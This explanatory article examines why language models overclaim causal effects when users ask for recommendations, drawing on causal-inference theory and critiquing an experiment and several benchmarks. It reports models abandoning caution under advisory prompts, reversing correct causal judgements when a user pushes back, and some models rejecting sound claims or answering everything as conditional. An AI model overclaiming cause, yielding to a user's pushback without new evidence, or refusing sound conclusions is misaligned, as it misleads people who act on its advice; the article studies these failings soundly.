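# Why asking for a recommendation makes language models overclaim causal knowledge

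## What a recommendation assumes about cause and effect

Many people use chat assistants built on large language models, such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, as advisers. A manager, for example, might paste in some figures and ask what to do about them. Such figures usually show an association, which means that two things vary together in the data, whatever the reason. Acting on them well mostly requires knowing whether changing one thing would change the other. Language models can explain this difference when a user asks what the figures mean, but when the user asks for a recommendation, they often answer as if the association showed cause and effect. This is causal overclaim, a statement or implication that X changes Y which is stronger than the available evidence supports. Its opposite, causal caution, means saying that the evidence does not establish a cause and giving a specific reason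 why not.

Suppose a consulting firm gives its consultants a generative AI tool, and the average time they need to write a report then falls by 40%. If someone asks whether this shows that the tool makes the work more efficient, a good answer is "not yet", because the firm may have changed its workflow in the same months, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the two effects. Now suppose someone sees the same figure and asks whether their own company should buy the tool, and the answer is a plan to license it, start with the teams that write the most reports, and budget for the hours saved. The plan doesn't include the claim that the tool caused the 40% fall, but budgeting for the saved hours assumes it. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) put this case and five others to four models, using both kinds of question. The models were nearly always cautious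 about causation when asked what the evidence showed, and mostly lost that caution when asked for advice, although three of the four stayed cautious both times on this particular case.

"Do X for the sake of Y" is good advice only if things go better with X than without it, so the adviser has to compare two futures, only one of which will happen. Wang, Wei and Labrecque (2026), in *Causal language jumps and non-alignments between clinical practice guidelines and original studies*, point out that a recommendation to give or withhold a treatment is causal by nature because it compares the consequences of the options. The computer scientist Judea Pearl observed in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) that the words "should I" mark a question as causal, just as "cause" and "preventing" do.

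### Seeing and doing

Statisticians write P(Y|X) for the probability of Y among the cases where X holds. Pearl's notation P(Y|do(X)) stands for the probability of Y if someone steps in and makes X hold. In *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (2021), P(Y|X) describes the people who already have a certain value of X, while P(Y|do(X)) describes the whole population after someone has fixed X at that value for everybody. The two probabilities can be far apart. When a barometer's reading is low, rain is likely, so P(rain | low reading) is high. Pushing the needle down by hand doesn't change the weather, so P(rain | do(low reading)) is just the ordinary chance of rain.

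*Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (2013) illustrates the same contrast with a garden sprinkler. Someone who sees that the sprinkler is on can infer that the season is dry and that it probably has not rained, but someone who switches it on can infer neither. Mathematically, switching it on removes the link from the season to the sprinkler and leaves every other link unchanged, so the sprinkler still wets the path, but the fact that it is on is no longer evidence about the weather.

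The intervention effect of X on Y is how Y would change if someone changed X. If X is either present or absent, the effect is the difference between P(Y|do(X)) and P(Y|do(not X)). *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* (Igelström, Craig and colleagues, 2022) defines the version researchers most often want, the average treatment effect, as the difference between the average outcome when everyone gets the treatment and the average outcome when nobody does. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person on the same occasion, so researchers have to compare different groups. This works only if the groups would have had the same average outcome under the same treatment, a condition epidemiologists call exchangeability. A randomised trial aims to meet this condition by assigning treatments at random.

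Without randomisation, the groups may differ from the start. Hammerton and Munafò (2021), in *Causal inference with observational data*, describe the well-known finding, from many studies, that people who drink no alcohol do worse on a range of measures than people who drink a little. A little alcohol may be beneficial, but the pattern has at least three other explanations. The first is confounding, where a third factor influences both the supposed cause and the outcome and so creates or distorts an association. Socio-economic status could do this by affecting both how people drink and how healthy they are. The second is reverse causation, where the outcome influences the supposed cause, as when people give up alcohol because they are already ill. The third is selection, where the way cases entered the data produces the pattern. Healthier drinkers may be more willing to take part in research,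 so the studies would overrepresent them. A vendor's collection of customer stories about a software tool has the same problem, since few vendors publish the stories of customers who bought the tool and failed.

A shop cannot work out from its sales records alone what would happen if it doubled its prices, because earlier price rises happened under other market conditions. According to Pearl, this is true however large the records grow. Better forecasting does not solve the problem either. *Everything Is Prediction*, a paper that otherwise argues for putting prediction first in statistics, gives the example of a variable that predicts an outcome very well because the outcome causes it. Adding that variable to a model improves the forecast but invalidates any causal interpretation of the model.

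### Two hundred firms

An association can be large and real and still give no reason to act. Suppose that of 200 firms, 100 are well run and 100 are badly run, and that 80 of the well-run firms and 20 of the badly run ones adopt a new tool. Well-run firms succeed 70% of the time and badly run firms 30% of the time, with or without the tool. Adopters then succeed 62% of the time and non-adopters 38%, even though the tool has no effect.

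| Firms | Number | Number that succeed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well run, with the tool | 80 | 56 | 70% |
| Well run, without it | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| Badly run, with the tool | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| Badly run, without it | 80 | 24 | 30% |
| All with the tool | 100 | 62 | 62% |
| All without it | 100 | 38 | 38% |

An analyst who has only the last two rows sees a gap of 24 percentage points and could truthfully write that adopters are about 1.6 times as likely to succeed as non-adopters. The first four rows show that the tool has no effect on success. Good management leads firms to buy the tool and, separately, leads them to succeed.

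The remedy is to compare like with like and then average over the whole population. If Z is the confounder, and the only one, Pearl gives the formula

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z) × P(Z), summed over the values of Z.

Half of all firms are well run, so the chance of success would be 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 30% = 50% whether every firm adopted the tool or none did. The raw success rate among adopters is 62% because 80% of them are well run (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30%). Among firms without the tool it is 38%, because only 20% of them are well run (0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 30%). The whole 24-point gap comes from this difference in the share of well-run firms.

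The formula is easy to apply once someone has decided what Z is and whether it comes before or after adoption, but that knowledge has to come from outside the table. Suppose the tool is a management system, and firms become well run because they adopt it, with 80% of adopters ending up well run compared with 20% of other firms. Every number in the table stays the same, but good management is now the route by which the tool works, so holding it fixed would hide the effect. If nothing else influences both adoption and success, adopting the tool raises a firm's chance of success from 38% to 62%, and adoption causes the whole 24-point difference. Pearl notes that the simple confounder diagram has no testable implications, so an analyst's trust in the adjusted figure has to rest entirely on the assumptions behind the diagram.

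This is a lot to ask of an adviser who has been given two percentages and asked for a plan. It also explains why causal caution includes naming a specific reason for doubt that the manager can check, such as that well-run firms may be the ones that buy the tool. "Correlation is not causation" is too general for this because it applies to every correlation.

### What makes a strategy effective

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright built a classic argument on this gap between evidence and action. *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies* (Cartwright, 1979) starts from a letter she received from TIAA-CREF, a company that insured college teachers. The company admitted that owning one of its life insurance policies would not make her live longer, but pointed out that the people it insured lived longer, on average, than customers of commercial insurers. Both statements can be true. Cartwright was arguing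 against Bertrand Russell's view that science needs only laws of association, which describe how often things occur together, and not laws about what causes what.

She starts from the claim that some strategies work and others do not. When the French were digging their canal in Central America, they found that spraying oil on the swamps stopped the spread of malaria and that burying contaminated blankets was useless. This was true regardless of what anyone believed, wanted or was willing to pay.

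The obvious test of whether a strategy S is effective for a goal G, which was also customary in decision theory, is whether G is more probable given S, or P(G|S) > P(G). The insurance policy passes this test because long life is more common among policyholders, but buying one would still be a poor way to live longer. The test can also miss a real cause. If smokers exercise enough, and exercise protects the heart more than smoking harms it, smokers as a group may have less heart disease than other people, even though smoking raises the risk both for people who exercise and for people who don't. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

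Cartwright's repair has the same form as the adjustment for the 200 firms. It holds fixed all the other factors that cause or prevent the goal, compares the goal's probability with and without the strategy inside each combination of those factors, and averages the results. A strategy is effective if the goal is, on average, more probable with it. The result depends on which factors are held fixed. Leaving out exercise makes smoking look healthy. Including irrelevant factors is just as bad, because holding fixed some third variable, correlated in the right way, will reverse almost any association.

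Her example is the graduate school at Berkeley, which was accused of discriminating against women because it admitted a smaller share of them than of men. Three researchers split the figures by department and the difference mostly vanished, because women had tended to apply to departments that rejected most applicants. This counts as a defence because we already know that applying to a crowded department gets people rejected. We also know that skating well doesn't, so nobody would have accepted the defence if the difference had vanished after a split by roller-skating ability. Anyone who uses probabilities to sort good strategies from bad therefore already needs causal laws to pick the right probabilities.

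Cartwright considers the objection that splits by irrelevant factors only seem to matter because finite data are noisy, and that the true probabilities would not change. She replies that these misleading correlations can pass any statistical test researchers set and can hold steady over time and across random samples, so anyone who calls them false needs some further ground for doing so. Others dispute her conclusion about what the world contains. In *Humean Effective Strategies*, Hoefer (2003) defends, for objective probabilities, a form of David Hume's view that causation is nothing more than regular patterns among events. A manager deciding whether to buy the tool doesn't need to settle this dispute over what causal laws ultimately are, because the insurance policy is a bad way to lengthen a life on either view.

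### Decisions that need only a forecast

Some good decisions, however, don't require knowing what causes the outcome. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) compares two decisions about rain. Someone in a drought who is deciding whether to pay for a rain dance needs to know whether dancing causes rain. Someone who sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella to work needs to know only how likely rain is, because the umbrella won't affect it.

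They put this into one equation. Let Y be the outcome (rain), let X₀ be the thing to decide, and let π be the payoff, which depends on both. The change in payoff from a small change in X₀ is

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀).

The first term is the direct benefit of the choice at a given level of Y. Estimating it requires a forecast of Y, since an umbrella, for example, is worth a lot in a downpour and nothing in sunshine. The second term is the benefit from changing Y, and estimating it requires an intervention effect. This term is zero for the umbrella because carrying one doesn't change the weather. A rain dance has a first term of zero, assuming it has no value apart from any rain it brings. Most real decisions involve both terms.

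Their example is hip and knee replacement among older Americans on Medicare, the public insurance scheme. The operation costs about $15,000, and recovery is painful and takes months, so it is futile for a patient who dies soon afterwards. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a statistical model on insurance claims from before the operation to forecast who would die between one and twelve months after it. Among the tenth of patients with the highest forecast risk, about 24% died in that period. Without needing to know why patients die, the researchers estimated by simulation that giving those operations to eligible patients of medium risk instead would avert about 10,500 futile operations a year and free $158 million for people who would live to benefit.

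It did require them to know that the surgery works, and they say that its benefits are well understood. Likewise, the commuter knows that umbrellas keep people dry. In both cases the payoff depends on causal knowledge so familiar that nobody needs to study it. The exception is real, but it covers decisions in which the effect of the action is already known and only the circumstances are in doubt. Wang and colleagues found something similar in medicine, rating 17 of 83 recommendations in their sample of diabetes guidelines as needing no causal evidence.

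Later researchers have found the distinction harder to maintain in practice. *Reimagining the machine learning life cycle to improve educational outcomes of students* objects that the scheme does not explicitly recognise the step from a prediction to an intervention. A school may know which pupils will probably fail without knowing what would help them. *From algorithms to action* points out that forecasts of cancer patients' outcomes assume doctors will go on treating patients as they always have. If doctors use the forecasts to change the treatment, that assumption no longer holds. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* examines the worst case. Suppose a hospital withholds a demanding therapy from patients with a poor forecast, and the therapy would have helped them. They do badly, the forecast looks accurate, and the hospital grows more confident in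 it.

Among the 200 firms, 62% of those that adopted the tool succeed, against 38% of the others. A bank deciding which firms to lend to may reasonably prefer adopters, whatever the reason for the difference. But a badly run firm that buys the tool in order to succeed wastes its money. If badly run firms learn that the bank favours adopters, they will buy the tool to get loans, and adoption will become a worse predictor of success. Users who ask for advice are nearly always in the firm's position, because they want to know what to change.

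### Sound advice on a doubtful cause

A decision that depends on an intervention's effect may not require a precise estimate of that effect. In *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021) consider a firm that will send an offer to any customer if doing so raises their chance of buying by at least one percentage point. If the true increase for a customer is two points, an analyst who estimates ten will still make the right decision, while one who estimates half a point will make the wrong one despite being much closer. Because the estimate only has to fall on the right side of the threshold, they argue that confounded data can sometimes work as well as clean data, or better. But confounding can also lead to the wrong decision, as it does with the 200 firms. The tool's true effect there is zero, so buying it at any price above zero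 loses money, yet a naive estimate of 24 points would justify spending a good deal on it.

The same reasoning applies when it is uncertain whether there is any effect at all. Suppose a manager thinks a tool that costs $100,000 has a 20% chance of bringing a benefit of $1,000,000 and an 80% chance of bringing nothing. The average value of adopting it is 0.2 × $1,000,000 − $100,000 = $100,000, compared with zero for doing nothing. It would therefore be sound advice to recommend the tool over doing nothing, but it would be overclaiming to say flatly that the tool works, because that claim is four times as likely to be false as true.

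The manager could also run a pilot, which costs $30,000 and shows conclusively whether the benefit is real. The manager would pay for the pilot in every case and for the tool only if it works, so the average value is 0.2 × ($1,000,000 − $100,000) − $30,000 = $150,000. That is $50,000 more than buying the tool without a pilot, because the pilot costs less than the $80,000 it saves on average by avoiding a useless purchase. With these figures, a pilot is the best choice for anyone who puts the chance of a real benefit between about 3% and 70%. Within that range, an adviser who doubts the benefit and one who thinks it likely should give the same advice, so a reader cannot infer the strength of the evidence from the advice, and the adviser has to state it separately.

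Health economists have long separated choosing a treatment from deciding whether to gather more information for a later choice. Claxton, Neumann and colleagues (2001), in *Bayesian Value-of-Information Analysis*, argue that the choice of treatment should follow expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability. In their view, the only valid reason to describe the uncertainty is to work out what more information would be worth. The separation is sound, but this view of uncertainty is too narrow for ordinary advice, where the client may also want to know how hard to defend the plan, when to abandon it and what to tell the board.

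The pilot is the better choice only under the conditions of the example. Real pilots are seldom conclusive, and waiting can be expensive. If the delay would forfeit more than a quarter of the million-dollar benefit, the manager should adopt at once. Rosner (2015) recalls a 1965 lecture in which the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill insisted that all scientific work is incomplete and that this gives nobody a freedom "to postpone the action that it appears to demand". Adopting too soon can also be a mistake. *Dangerous Omissions* (Griffin, Claxton and colleagues, 2006) argues that deciding on expected benefit alone goes wrong when the agency that approves a technology has no power to commission or require further research. Before recommending "adopt now and study it as you go", an adviser should ask whether anyone will do the studying.

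Refusing to advise can also be a mistake. A model that tells the manager only that correlation does not establish causation is correct, but the manager forgoes $150,000. Giving advice on weak evidence is often right, so the presence of advice is a poor sign of causal overclaim. Better signs are the reasons an answer gives for its recommendation and how firmly it recommends. "Run a pilot, because we do not know whether the tool or good management explains these firms' results" is sound on both counts. "Run a pilot to confirm the gains that other firms have achieved with the tool" recommends the same action but treats the tool as the cause of those gains, which nobody has established. An answer can also be too firm without giving any reasons. For example, "roll this out across the company this quarter" makes no allowance for the 80% chance that the tool does nothing. Panels that write medical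 guidelines often grade the certainty of the evidence and the strength of the recommendation separately, whereas a language model can combine the two in one confident sentence.

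## The same data under an academic question and a request for advice

In May 2026, Okumura ran the most direct test of whether a request for advice makes models less careful about causes. The experiment tested two of Anthropic's Claude models (Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7), OpenAI's GPT 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on six scenarios about organisations that had adopted generative AI. In each scenario, some result had changed or improved, but the evidence could not establish that AI was the reason. Each scenario had an academic prompt and an advisory prompt. Each model answered each prompt ten times, each time in a fresh session with no system prompt (the standing instructions a developer can put before a conversation). This produced 60 academic and 60 advisory answers per model, or 480 in total.

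Claude Opus 4.7, one of the four models in the test, then scored every answer from 0 to 3:

- 0: the answer treats the association as cause and effect, with no reservation.
- 1: it has a general reservation, such as "please consider carefully", but no specific alternative explanation.
- 2: it names a specific alternative, such as a confounder, reverse causation or a biased measurement.
- 3: it also discusses intervention effects, what would have happened otherwise or the need for a control group, and describes the limits of the evidence accurately.

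Okumura counted a score of 2 or more as causal caution, so a general reservation was not enough.

Sonnet, Opus and GPT reached the threshold in all 60 of their academic answers, and Gemini did so in 55 (91.7%). In the advisory condition, Sonnet reached it in 10, Opus in 11, GPT in 10 and Gemini in 4, which is between 6.7% and 18.3%. Every model's rate fell by more than 80 percentage points, and the differences between models in the advisory condition were small enough to be due to chance.

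Many of the answers below the threshold still contained a general warning, though not one that explained what might be wrong. Opus averaged 1.12 points on the advisory prompts and Gemini 0.47. Since an answer below the threshold can only score 0 or 1, these averages imply that between 69% and 92% of Opus's failing answers included such a warning, compared with about a third of Gemini's.

### What the advisory prompts contained

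Nearly all of the drop came from five of the six scenarios.

| Scenario | Result in the academic prompt | Request in the advisory prompt | Cautious advisory answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report writing | Consultants at one firm need 40% less time per report | How to judge whether to adopt AI, given the same 40% | 34 of 40 |
| Workforce | AI investment and job cuts have a correlation of 0.61 | How to structure a proposal to use AI for job cuts | 0 of 40 |
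| Investment decisions | Adopters approve more projects, with better early returns | How to explain the benefits so that a committee approves | 1 of 40 |
| Think tank | Output of research reports is up 30% a year | How to plan a full rollout that a supervisor has ordered | 0 of 40 |
| Meetings | Routine meetings are fewer and more tasks get finished | Where to start with AI agents | 0 of 40 |
| Decision speed | Management decisions take 25% less time | How to present AI's benefits to the board | 0 of 40 |

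Okumura attributes the contrast to the type of question. Five of the advisory prompts presuppose that the user will act, and the models were cautious in 1 of 200 answers to them. The report-writing prompt ends with "How should we judge this?", which leaves the decision open, and the models were cautious in 34 of 40 answers. Those 34 were all ten answers from each of Sonnet, Opus and GPT, and four from Gemini. Okumura split the prompts by question type only after seeing the outputs, and presents the split as exploratory.

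The full prompts in the paper's appendix suggest another explanation. In the academic version of the think-tank pair, the user describes a think tank whose output of research reports had risen 30% one year after it adopted generative AI. The user adds that people often cite the case as a productivity success, and asks whether it shows that AI makes knowledge workers more productive. In the advisory version, the user says a supervisor has ordered the department to fully adopt generative AI to improve productivity, and asks how to draw up the plan. This version does not include the think tank, the 30% rise or any other evidence.

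The same is true of the other four scenarios in which the models' caution disappeared. The main text describes the statistics as identical in both conditions, but a note in the appendix explains that Okumura deliberately left them out of the advisory prompts to vary only the context, and regards them as shared background. The models did not have that background, because each answer came from a fresh session. In five of the six scenarios, then, they gave advice without any data, rather than overlooking a weakness in it.

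The headline figure of 1 in 200 shows that models seldom question a user's causal assumption, such as that AI will raise productivity or speed up decisions. Managers often ask for help this way, and a good consultant would want to know what the expectation rests on. But the figure cannot show that models over-read a correlation when a user wants advice, because those prompts contain no correlation. Accepting a user's assumption is a different failing, and in some of these cases a milder one, since a person whose boss has ordered a rollout has not asked whether it is a good idea.

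The report-writing scenario is the experiment's only test of the same figure under both kinds of question. Sonnet, Opus and GPT named a specific alternative explanation in every academic and advisory answer, so their caution did not drop. Gemini named one in four of its ten advisory answers. The paper does not break down academic scores by scenario, but Gemini missed the threshold in only five academic answers across all scenarios, so at least five of its ten on report writing must have met it. Its number of cautious answers therefore fell by between one and six.

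The 34 answers show that a business setting is not enough to remove causal caution. The user in that prompt runs a company, wants to use another firm's case as a reference, and never mentions causes, yet three of the four models raised the problem every time. It is unclear why, because the prompt differs from the other five in at least two ways. It includes the 40% figure, and it asks how to judge rather than how to proceed. Giving a model the figure and asking for a rollout plan would help separate these differences, but nobody seems to have published that test, or any replication of the experiment, by early December 2026.

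### Other differences between the two conditions

The academic prompts also direct the model's attention to causes. They open with an instruction to examine the data "from the perspective of causal relationships" and close by asking whether AI produced the result. The rubric gives points for discussing causes, so these cues would raise a model's score even if it knew no more about causation. In a second experiment, Okumura found that sending nearly the same phrase after the advice brought caution back in most answers, so the phrase clearly has a considerable effect. Some of the gap between the conditions must therefore reflect whether the prompt raised the subject of causes.

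The rubric's examples of an answer that deserves 0 are "It is effective", which is a causal claim, and "You should adopt it", which is only advice and can be sound even when the cause is in doubt. The judge model's instructions, as printed in the appendix, include only the definitions, so the examples may have done little harm. But the definitions don't cover answers that make no claim about any correlation, so a competent rollout plan written for someone who supplied no evidence can only get 0 or 1. The scale measures whether an answer is cautious, and an answer can lack caution without overclaiming a cause.

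To check the judge, Okumura scored 50 of Opus's advisory answers without seeing the judge's marks. The two agreed on 90% of them and never differed by more than a point. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.79. This is good evidence that the judge applied the rubric to Opus's advisory answers as its author would have, but it doesn't show that the rubric measures the right thing. Opus, as judge, may also have been lenient towards its own answers, but that would not explain why GPT's and Gemini's scores fell just as far.

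All the prompts were in Japanese and all six scenarios concerned AI at work, so it is unknown whether the pattern holds in English or for questions about medicine or marketing. The reported p-values, all below 10⁻²², are misleading because they are calculated as if every answer were a separate observation, but ten answers to one prompt mostly show how a model responds to that prompt. A claim about requests for advice in general rests on six pairs of prompts, however often each one is run.

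### A design that would separate the causes

The three groups of prompts differ in almost every way. The last row shows the combination that matters most to a manager who already has figures.

| Prompts | Setting | Mentions causes | Request | Includes the results | Cautious answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six academic | Academic | Yes | Assess the evidence | Yes | 235 of 240 |
| Report-writing advisory | Management | No | Judge whether to adopt | Yes | 34 of 40 |
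| Other five advisory | Management | No | Plan or pitch | No | 1 of 200 |
| Missing | Management | No | Plan or pitch | Yes | Unknown |

A factorial experiment, which tries every combination of the factors, would fill the gaps. Every prompt would include the results, but the prompts would vary in setting (a seminar or a management meeting), cue (with or without a phrase about causal relationships) and requested format (an assessment or a rollout plan), giving eight prompts per scenario. In one, a student in a seminar would get the think tank's 30% and have to write a rollout plan, with no mention of causes. In another, a manager would get the same 30% and ask only what it shows. Researchers could measure how much the data contribute by adding a ninth prompt, in which the manager asks for a plan and supplies no results.

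If models became less cautious whenever the user asked for a plan, even in an academic setting, the request would be the cause. If their caution depended only on whether the prompt mentioned causes, they would simply be answering the question as asked. The two factors might also interact, so that asking for a plan reduces caution only when the prompt doesn't mention causes. In that case, one extra sentence from the user would solve most of the problem.

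The number of scenarios matters more than the number of repeats. Forty scenarios, with nine prompts each and three answers per prompt, would give an affordable 1,080 answers per model. Some scenarios should contain strong evidence, such as a randomised trial, so that a model cannot do well by repeating the same doubts every time. Scorers should record separately whether the answer states or implies that AI caused the result, whether it gives a specific reason for doubt, and how firmly it recommends action. An answer such as "Run a pilot first, because the firm changed its workflow in the same months" would then get full credit, even though it is advice.

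### Whether models can recognise weak evidence

The academic answers suggest that current models can give the standard reasons why a correlation might mislead. But those prompts were short and contained a direct question about causes. Other researchers have written prompts in which the weakness in the data is harder to find.

In *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) built CausalPitfalls, a benchmark with 75 questions and 75 simulated datasets of more than 500 cases each. In one dataset, a drug seems to help patients overall but harms both the young and the old (Simpson's paradox again). The researchers tested ten models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025, in two ways. Under direct prompting, the models read the raw data and answered, while under code-assisted prompting they wrote a program to analyse the data and answered from its output. Models earned points on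 a rubric for spotting and handling the problem, and the score is the percentage of available points.

Even the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, averaged only 41% with direct prompting and 43% when it wrote code. Code helped much more on the questions about confounding and selection, where o4-mini rose from 41% to 62% and GPT-4.1 from 17% to 47%. So some of the apparently poor causal judgement came from difficulty doing statistics on a raw table. The weakest models' programs often failed, and Mistral-7B's overall score fell from 14% to 8%.

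Every question came in five wordings, from very easy to very hard. For Simpson's paradox, the easiest wording names the confounder, tells the model to adjust for it and asks for a recommendation. The hardest just asks whether the treatment affects the outcome. Under direct prompting, o4-mini scored 61% on the easiest wordings and 18% on the hardest. If asking for a recommendation made models less cautious, we would expect the opposite. But the easiest wordings also contain hints, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of asking for advice.

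The two hardest wordings are more informative because neither asks for a recommendation and, in the Simpson's paradox questions, they differ mainly in one phrase, "considering potential confounders". Without it, o4-mini's average over all the challenges fell from 31% to 18%, GPT-4.1's from 17% to 8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 13% to 8%. These drops are only a rough estimate of the phrase's effect, since other challenges may use other phrases. They do support the suspicion that the cue in Okumura's academic prompts caused much of the difference between those prompts and the requests for advice.

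Du and colleagues also found that models overclaimed causation. They simulated data on a drink's health effects and labelled the drink "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash concluded that HealthPlus was good for people and UltraSugar was bad for them, regardless of what the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet concluded that the drink was beneficial in all four combinations of label and data. With real data on research grants in the Netherlands, every model they tested attributed the gap between men's and women's success rates to gender bias or Simpson's paradox, although a proper analysis supports neither explanation.

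### Answers with no room for doubt

Models overclaim more easily when the required answer leaves no room for reservations. In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) adapted a classic psychology task in which the data contain no association. They wrote 1,000 sets of medical records, each covering 20 to 100 patients who recovered equally often with and without a treatment. The models had to rate the treatment's effectiveness from 0 to 100, and the right answer was always 0. The average rating was 76 for GPT-4o mini, 41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 33 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o mini never answered 0, and even Gemini did so for only about a fifth of the scenarios.

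The prompt explains some of these numbers. It required a bare number and forbade any explanation, so a model could not write that the records showed no benefit. It also labelled 50, the middle of the scale, as "quite effective", so a model that picked the midpoint because it was unsure would appear to endorse the drug. The median answer for both Claude and Gemini was 50. In the one scenario the paper prints in full, 13 of the 26 treated patients and 3 of the 6 untreated patients recovered, so a rating of 50 there might be the recovery rate. Neither explanation accounts for GPT-4o mini's average of 76, which looks like a real failure to compare the two groups. All three models date from 2024, and nobody has reported the same test on current ones.

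Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026), in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, measured how confident models are about causal links when given only variable names and descriptions. They took six published causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects, and asked 12 open-weight models (which anybody can download) about every ordered pair of variables (A, B) in each diagram. The models answered yes or no to whether A directly causes B and stated their confidence from 0 to 100.

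The models claimed a direct link from A to B in 40.0% of the cases where A affected B only through something else, as exposure to a virus affects a test result through infection. They also claimed one in 36.0% of the cases where the direct link ran from B to A, which is like claiming that a positive test causes infection. The rate was 28.2% for all other pairs without a direct link. The models stated a confidence of 80 or higher for more than 80% of their false claims about indirect and reversed links.

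For someone who wants advice, getting the direction of causation wrong is worse than calling an indirect cause direct. Reversing infection and test result would lead to the wrong action, because changing a test result doesn't prevent an infection. Mistaking exposure for a direct cause of positive tests would seldom do harm, since avoiding exposure still prevents them. Some of the errors may also be disputable, because the makers of each diagram chose what to include.

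The models' stated confidence did not reliably indicate which answers were right. A useful confidence score should be higher for a randomly chosen correct answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one well over half the time. This happened about 45% of the time for the larger models and about 36% for the smaller ones, which is worse than chance. Kumar and colleagues then gave four of the models a third option, that neither variable directly causes the other, but it did not reliably help. On the largest diagram, Llama 3.3 70B still drew an arrow between 91% of the pairs that had none. So being forced to answer yes or no cannot fully explain overclaiming, at least in these models, which are smaller than the ones most people use for advice.

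### Naming the flaw and still endorsing the claim

A model can also recognise a problem and then disregard it. *CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,147 short cases, each with a causal claim to assess, and marks which claims the evidence supports and what is wrong with the others. On 1,000 of these cases, five models named the flaw between 77% and 91% of the time. But in roughly half of all the cases, they named it and then gave a final answer that did not follow from it, for example noting a likely confounder and accepting the claim anyway.

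Under Okumura's scoring, an answer that names a confounder and then recommends a full rollout because of the 40% would still score 2 and count as cautious. Even some of the 34 good answers might do this, and the published scores don't show whether they do.

"Roughly half" is a loose estimate. In another test, Geng and colleagues used 1,360 cases in which an association makes a false causal claim tempting. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted the false claim in only 1.5% of them and GPT-5.2 in 3.7%. Yet in the test on naming flaws, which included five models, 55% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cases showed the mismatch. The two tests used different cases and scoring, and the size of the gap evidently depends heavily on both.

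They also held a case fixed and changed only what the user said, a control that Okumura's comparison lacks. After a model had judged a causal claim, the user challenged its answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 97% to 27%, while GPT-5.2's fell only from 88% to 85%. A conversation can therefore change a model's causal judgements without new evidence, and some models are far more susceptible than others. But the user in these tests was disagreeing with the model, and a request for advice may have a different effect.

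Models can also be too cautious. In a balanced set of 100 sound and unsound claims, Claude Haiku 3.5 rejected 96% of the unsound claims but accepted only 40% of the sound ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected every unsound claim and accepted 60% of the sound ones, while GPT-5.2 accepted 90%. Chang (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, found a related problem with questions about what would have happened if something had been different. GPT-5.2 correctly rejected only 20% of the invalid claims in these questions, compared with 75% for the older GPT-4 Turbo, largely because it kept answering that the matter was conditional.

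In all six of Okumura's scenarios, the right answer was to withhold a causal conclusion. A model that can tell good evidence from bad would get a perfect academic score, but so would one that lists possible confounders for every study. Sonnet, Opus and GPT all got perfect scores, and the experiment cannot show which kind of model they are.

### Newer models and harder decisions

Tests from the second half of 2026 suggest that the best models have become much better at recognising when data cannot answer a causal question. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) gave models a story, a table of data and a question. When the story implied that no analysis of the data could yield the effect, the correct response was to abstain. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 96% of the tasks that had a right-or-wrong answer. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were both in Okumura's experiment, passed 81% and 79%.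 These rates combine abstentions with other kinds of answer, so they do not show how often a model claimed an effect it should have declined to estimate. The answer format also explicitly offered abstention as an option, which a manager asking for a plan does not usually do.

On business data, the same model may also do well on one attempt and badly on the next. Łabędzki, Miziuła and colleagues (2026), in *Business Utility of Large Language Models as Exploratory Data Analysis Agents*, simulated a supply chain in which some producers deliver poor batches and shops later lose sales. The models had to work out from the records which combinations of supplier and product were responsible. The score is the number of combinations correctly named, divided by the number that were either named or truly responsible, so it penalises wrongly named combinations as well as missed ones.

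Across 300 runs with 15 model configurations, the average score was 0.36. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.87 at its highest reasoning setting but 0.37 at a low one. When the signal in the data was weaker, the average over all configurations fell to 0.23. Most configurations also varied widely between runs on identical data, so a user who asks once can't tell whether they got a good run. Most of the researchers worked at deepsense.ai, an AI company, and the benchmark covers a single business problem. It tests whether models can find a cause, and a model that honestly answered that the records don't settle the question would have received no credit.

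*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the whole path from evidence to recommendation. In each task, a language model investigates a simulated system that has started to fail, such as a greenhouse or a data centre. The system has about 25 controls, most of which do not address the cause, and the story does not help identify the ones that do. The model may run up to 15 experiments and must then recommend a fix and explain what went wrong. The researchers accept the result if the fix achieves at least 90% of the best possible improvement and the explanation is mostly right. They designed the tasks so that a fix chosen from correlations alone will usually fail.

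GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 43% of the test systems, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in less than 4%, although it got 96% of the answers right in a companion test where the causal question was already spelled out. GPT-6 Astra got only 62% of those questions right under the same set-up. A model's performance on academic causal questions is therefore a poor predictor of the quality of its advice.

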